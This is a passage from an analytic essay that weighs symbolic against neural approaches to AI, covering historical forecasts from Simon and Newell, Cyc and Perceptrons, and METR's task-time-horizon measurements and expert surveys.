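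When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle. Both sides knew about such mistakes. Marcus took them as a sign that the network did not understand how the parts of a sentence fit together and never would. Browning and LeCun expected them to become rarer with better training.

The gold medals of 2025 support Browning and LeCun's view that networks don't need a built-in symbolic engine to reason reliably. If they did, two of them would have been unlikely to write five complete olympiad proofs each without one. But Marcus has a good case that explicit tools are still worth having, because no one would have accepted a 17-million-line proof if the only evidence for it had been a language model's output.

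Dividing the credit more exactly may be impossible, because the parts depend on each other. AlphaGeometry's engine solved 14 problems alone and 25 with the network. Suppose the network alone would have solved none, as was true of GPT-4, a different language model that Trinh and colleagues tested. It would then be equally correct to credit the network with the 11 problems it added to the engine's 14, or to credit the engine with all 25 because the network could solve none without it.

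It is more useful to ask how well each part can be replaced. The network matters more when the sensible next steps are harder to list. In geometry, simple heuristics replaced the network with little loss. In chess, removing the network lowers the program's rating by about 250 points, but the program is still far stronger than any person. In research mathematics, no known set of written rules can do what Claude did, whereas human reviewers can replace Lean, though they are slower and less reliable.

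### What the explicit systems lack

The purely explicit systems that succeeded all lacked general ability, which makes them narrow in Goertzel's sense. EQP could not play chess, Deep Blue could not prove theorems, HAGeo cannot attempt an olympiad problem in algebra, and Stockfish would need new code to play draughts.

The satisfiability solver is the closest to an exception. Engineers use the same kind of program to find faults in computer chips, plan timetables and check software, and it needs no new rules for each subject. Wu's method is also broad within geometry, since it applies to any theorem that people can express as equations. But both work only after someone has put the problem into the right form. Heule and his colleagues worked out how to turn a question about infinitely many numbers into a finite list of statements about red and blue, and the solver processed that list without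 any rules about numbers.

Neural networks can be narrow too. AlphaGeometry's can only suggest additions to diagrams, and Stockfish's can only evaluate chess positions. Of the systems covered here, only large language models such as Claude have general ability. They can work on number theory, cryptography and everyday questions without a new program for each. They learned from an enormous range of human writing, which no explicit system has managed to use on the same scale.

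Narrow victories are therefore weak evidence that explicit logic could surpass human intelligence across the board. Fast search would probably have beaten people at some well-defined tasks whether or not a general explicit system was possible, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A purely explicit system that could read an unfamiliar problem, decide how to represent it and solve it would be much stronger evidence.

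So far, people and neural networks have done the work of translating problems into formal language. Duan and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to translate the text of their 409 geometry problems into formal descriptions. Fewer than 20% of its translations passed an automatic check, and people had to correct many of the rest by hand. AlphaProof's translator was good enough to produce 80 million formal statements for training, but experts still translated the 2024 olympiad problems.

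## Why early results forecast so badly

Deep Blue and EQP did roughly what Simon and Newell had predicted, but about 30 years late. Lenat's forecasts for Cyc missed by more, while researchers who dismissed neural networks around 1970 underestimated them. Both optimists and pessimists about symbolic AI still argue from early results, so it is important to know when such results are a good guide to later progress.

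### Simon and Newell's predictions

In a November 1957 speech, published the next year, Simon and Newell made four predictions for the next ten years. Simon added a much broader one in a 1965 book.

| Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | EQP solved the Robbins problem in 1996, though a person had posed it |
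| A computer will write music that critics value | 1967 | In 1997 an audience mistook a piece by David Cope's program EMI for Bach, but critics disagreed about its music |
| Most psychological theories will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | 1967 | Many psychologists adopted computer models, but most theories never took this form |
| Machines will be able to do any work a man can do (Simon, 1965) | 1985 | Still not true in late 2026 |

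The main result behind the first four was the Logic Theorist, a program that Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw completed in 1956. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic, and one of its proofs was shorter than the book's. Simon and Newell concluded that the world now had "machines that can think, that can learn and that can create" (quoted in Roitblat, 2025, *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*). They expected these machines to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future".

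But those theorems had short proofs, and searching for a proof becomes much harder as the proof gets longer. If every step offers 10 choices, there are 100,000 possible sequences of 5 steps and a million billion of 15. A computer 1,000 times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Good heuristics reduce the number of choices, but those that work for elementary logic may not help with harder mathematics.

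The chess and theorem predictions were right about what explicit methods could do, but the work took four times as long as predicted. The 1965 prediction was a different kind of claim because it was about a machine that can do any job, and no series of narrow successes amounts to such a machine.

### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, the critic who thought common sense was mostly know-how, used the name "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that a first success lies on a continuous path to the final goal, so that any improvement counts as progress towards it. He credited the idea to Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

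Chess is an exception. The program Mac Hack had a rating of about 1,500 in the late 1960s, typical of a club player, and beat Dreyfus in 1967. The program Belle reached about 2,250, a master's rating, in 1983. A straight line through those two points reaches 2,800, about the world champion's level, in the mid-1990s, a forecast that would have been only a few years off. Mac Hack already played complete games against people, and later programs got better at the same task largely by searching more positions on faster computers.

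Machine translation is a much better example. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, thought practical translation might be only three to five years away. In 1966 an official committee found no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and most American funding ended. The team had chosen sentences that suited the program's vocabulary and rules, so the program seldom faced the hardest part of translation, which is using knowledge of the world to choose between meanings. Bar-Hillel's example was "The box was in the pen," where "pen" means a playpen.

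Roitblat describes this as a general pattern, in which people turn a vague problem into a precise one before the computer starts. He uses a puzzle to show what a program can miss. Two opposite corners, both red, are cut off a chessboard, and the question is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A program could try arrangements one after another. That might be practical on a small board, but the number of arrangements grows very quickly, from about 13 million ways to cover a complete 8-by-8 board to about 259 billion for a 10-by-10 board. A person may notice instead that each domino covers one red and one black square. The cut board has 30 red squares and 32 black ones, so the task is impossible, and the same argument works for a board of any even size. If a program solves small boards by trying arrangements, that is weak evidence that it will ever find this argument.

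Early success is a good guide to later progress when the first program already does the whole task and keeps improving with more of the same resource, but a poor one when people have removed the difficult part of the task. Eurisko's tournament wins are partly an example of the second case, because it had a simulator to score its fleets.

Critics can also see a first-step fallacy where there isn't one. Roitblat argued in 2025 that language models could report solutions that people had written about but could not solve insight problems with no known answer. The next year, models helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and solved many other open problems in mathematics. He could reply that mathematics is unusually precise and that people chose most of the problems, but that objection is narrower than his original one. Anyone who alleges a first-step fallacy needs to identify what the approach cannot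 do and explain why developing it further will not help.

### Lenat's forecasts for Cyc

Lenat's forecasts are unusually easy to check because he gave dates for Cyc's progress. Cyc contained about a million hand-entered assertions in 1995, and the number then doubled about every six years. The table's estimates for 2007 and 2011 are based on that growth rate.

| Lenat's claim | Date | What happened |
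|---|---|---|
| Cyc will direct its own learning | About 1995 | People were still entering its knowledge by hand |
| Cyc will direct its own learning within ten years (made in 1995) | 2005 | In 2006 a system that added facts from the web got only about half its sentences right |
| Cyc will have 100 million assertions | 2007 | It had roughly 4 million |
| Cyc will know all that humanity knows | 2011 | It had roughly 6 million assertions and still could not learn mainly by reading |
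| Cyc is "done" | 2016 | Staff were still checking every new assertion by hand in 2023 |

Lenat used "done" to mean that most of the knowledge left to add concerned specialised fields. This was more modest than the earlier claims that Cyc would learn such knowledge for itself.

To reach 100 million assertions by 2007, Cyc would have had to double in size every 22 months from 1995. At its actual rate, it would reach that number in about 2035. Lenat could have noticed the shortfall within a few years by counting the assertions.

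Even a correct forecast of the count would have been weak evidence of Cyc's intelligence. Cyc's staff could have met the 2007 target without adding any new knowledge, by writing out the roughly 100 million statements covered by their single rule about species. The count can even fall when the knowledge base improves, if one general rule replaces many special cases.

Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* puts Cyc at more than 25 million assertions and Google's Knowledge Graph, a database that supports its search engine, at more than 500 billion facts. The Knowledge Graph is about 20,000 times larger by this measure, but it is not proportionally better at reasoning. Its facts are mostly simpler, which is another reason totals are misleading.

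People had also entered most of Cyc's assertions themselves, so the number of assertions measured effort more directly than results. Lenat's theory of thresholds implied that enough effort would eventually produce a learner, but he had no evidence about how ability changed with size. He could have got some by giving Cyc the same set of unfamiliar questions each time it doubled in size, with the specialised reasoners unchanged. A rise in its score from 20% to 30% to 40% would have been a reason to expect more from the next doubling, and if the score had stayed at 20%, the project could have changed direction decades earlier.

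### *Perceptrons* and the opposite error

Neural networks also began with exaggerated promises. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a simple network that learns to sort its inputs into two classes. The *New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which funded the work, expected a machine that would eventually walk, talk and be conscious.

A basic perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that machines of this kind cannot compute some simple functions. The best-known example is "exclusive or", which should give yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The perceptron then has to satisfy four conditions:

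- Both inputs off, answer no: 0 ≤ t
- Only the first on, answer yes: w₁ > t
- Only the second on, answer yes: w₂ > t
- Both on, answer no: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than t. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

An extra layer solves the problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is on, another that both are on, and a third can turn on when the first is active and the second is not. Researchers knew that networks with several layers could do more but, as Roitblat recounts, they knew of no way to train them. Minsky and Papert gave their "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to more layers would prove "sterile", but called for research to test this.

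Their intuition was wrong, although their theorems were correct. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that adjusts every weight in a network according to its contribution to the error. In 2012 a network trained this way easily won a major image-recognition contest. It had about 60 million weights and had learned from 1.2 million photographs, while Rosenblatt's machine took its input from 400 light sensors.

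Many researchers had abandoned neural networks in the meantime. The book was only one reason. Symbolic programs were also producing more impressive results, and computers were too slow to train large networks. But people often treated a proof about networks with one trainable layer as if it applied to all neural networks.

### Should researchers write off symbolic AI?

The revival of neural networks shows that an approach can look hopeless for decades and still succeed, but it does not show that symbolic AI will. People remember the approaches that came back. Electric cars nearly disappeared in the early 20th century and returned when batteries improved, but steam cars disappeared at about the same time and never returned.

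The two cases also differ in how much effort went into them. Failure is strong evidence against an approach only if people tried hard enough that a workable approach would probably have succeeded. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an approach can produce general intelligence with the tools of its time. If a serious effort would succeed half the time with a workable approach, its failure lowers that 10% to about 5%. If a few poorly funded researchers would have only a 5% chance of success with it, their failure lowers the 10% to about 9.5%. These probabilities are invented, but neural network research in the 1970s was closer to the poorly funded case. Symbolic AI was the main approach for about 40 years, so its failure to produce general intelligence is closer to the failure of a serious effort.

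Faster computers may make possible what was impossible in 1980. They do not help much when people have to write every rule, so they would do little for another project like Cyc. They help far more with searching for proofs or programs, so a symbolic system that learns its own rules could benefit. Nobody has tried to build a general system of this kind on a scale close to that of a modern language model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Cyc cost about $200 million over four decades, but most of that went to a method that relied on people writing the rules.

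The lack of investment is partly justified. Companies spent more on neural networks after 2012 because larger networks with more data kept giving better results. Self-taught symbolic systems have not improved with scale in this way across many subjects. AM and Eurisko found fewer useful things the longer they ran, and even a fast modern program for learning rules needs people to restrict its search. This is some evidence against the approach, though small experiments might miss an ability that appears only at a much larger scale.

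In 1969 neural network research lacked something fairly specific, a way to train networks with several layers. Symbolic AI lacks a way to turn ordinary language and observations into useful formal statements without relying on people or neural networks. A discovery that solved this problem would be a good reason to reconsider the approach. Until then, it seems reasonable to give up on writing general intelligence by hand but continue some research on symbolic systems that learn. This judgment doesn't apply to hybrids, since Belle and Marcus and others can already point to successful ones.

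### A curve that measures performance

METR, a California non-profit that tests AI systems, produces a much more useful growth curve than Cyc's. The curve tracks models' time horizons, meaning the length of task a model can complete with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines length as the time a human expert would need. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour should therefore succeed at about half the tasks that take an expert an hour, though it may finish them in minutes.

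Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how the original version works. METR assembled 228 tasks related to software and paid engineers to attempt them, usually about four attempts per task. It combined the times of the successful attempts into a human time for each task. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's figure. It then ran each AI model on the tasks and fitted this equation:

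log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, α describes the model's ability, and β describes how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero.

For example, suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and β is 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the right-hand side becomes −1.2 and the probability of success is about 23%. The model would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less, so a long 50% horizon does not make it reliable on tasks of that length.

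METR's first analysis, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The number of assertions in Cyc also grew exponentially, though 20 times more slowly. The more important difference is that METR counts the tasks a system completes rather than the knowledge it is given.

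The full title of METR's update adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". It is expensive to measure reliably how long people take on tasks that last days, and tasks with checkable results may not represent the rest of a job. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that required more judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

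Horizons also depend on the kind of task. In 2025, METR researchers applied the method to other kinds of tasks and found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.

Outside researchers have mostly confirmed the growth but questioned what the individual numbers mean. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are not much harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth, and they note that the method does not build in the trend, because it calculates horizons without using the models' release dates.

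*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, since a consistent error as large as the differences between human testers could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The check could not test whether METR had recruited better engineers for the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

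A bigger concern is that the curve may not apply to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections based on METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal research. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Real work may include unclear instructions and goals that nobody can check automatically. This gap resembles the one between the 1954 translation demonstration and real translation, but it is smaller in one important respect because the models already do some of the real work.

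Even people who use the curve make mistakes with it. In January 2026, when the best model managed about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within two months METR had estimated a new model at about 12 hours, though the estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her original figure, but it comes from a different set of tasks, so we can't tell from it which of her two judgements was better. She could discover a possible error in two months, while Lenat's theory went without a comparable test for decades.

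No comparable curve exists for a purely symbolic general system. Chess ratings and annual contests for theorem provers track narrow abilities, and Cycorp never published repeated scores on a fixed set of varied tasks. Researchers could build such a record by giving a symbolic system tasks from many subjects in ordinary English, without first translating them into formal logic. The first scores would probably be close to zero. A steady rise, without people adding rules for each subject, would be much better evidence than another victory at a single task.

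### What experts have expected

Without a trend to extrapolate, people often ask experts. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, a range that includes Simon's 20 years. Experts gave dates much like those of non-experts, and the predictions current at the time closely resembled ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala pointed out that experts tend to judge well when they get quick feedback. Someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years waits too long for feedback to learn from it.

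This record shows that the predicted dates were unreliable, not that human-level AI is always 20 years away. Pessimistic experts have also forecast badly. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from a 2006 conference held 50 years after the one that gave AI its name. Asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of the 123 people who answered said in more than 50 years, and another 41% said never. Few of them can have expected the systems that existed 20 years later, even if those systems still fall short of that demanding standard.

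Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. They received 170 responses from four groups of researchers, a response rate of 31%. One question asked which approaches "might contribute the most" to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. People could choose more than one, and some of the results were:

| Approach | Chosen by |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
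| Designs that combine several mental abilities | 42.0% |
| Methods learned from how the brain computes | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| Nothing will ever work | 17.8% |

Today's best systems combine neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets. Fewer than 40% of respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey chose any one of these, even though the combination was starting to win contests at the time. The low score for logic-based systems is therefore weak evidence against them. Müller and Bostrom attached little significance to the particular options, which they had included partly to make people think before giving dates.

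A more recent survey supports symbolic AI less than press coverage suggests. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a report on the future of AI research. According to Scientific American, the "vast majority" of members said that neural networks alone would not be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. But the survey asked a broader question, which was how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Someone who expected success to come from a new kind of neural network, with no symbolic part, could also give those answers.

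Another question was what minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques would be needed to reach human-level reasoning. AAAI reports that 61.8% of those who answered put it at 50% or more, including 24.8% who put it at 75% or more. The other 38.2% put it at 25% or less.

These figures are weaker support for symbolic AI than they appear. Only slightly over 55% of the respondents, or about 260 people, chose to answer the questions on reasoning, and 79% of them said the topic was relevant to their own research. The meaning of "50% symbolic" is also unclear. Whether AlphaGeometry is mostly symbolic or mostly neural, for example, could depend on whether one counts deductions or computing time. Most of those who wanted a large symbolic share may have had hybrids in mind, since 76.9% considered it very important to combine learning with reasoning.

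The survey also came before July 2025, when two language models reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad without a formal checker. That result bears directly on how far reasoning requires symbolic methods, so the respondents might answer differently now. Rich Sutton had not changed his mind by November 2025. He told Scientific American that adding a hand-built symbolic element was "probably a mistake". The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who uses both kinds of method, called Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea", but she thought symbols can help a system apply what it knows to new situations.
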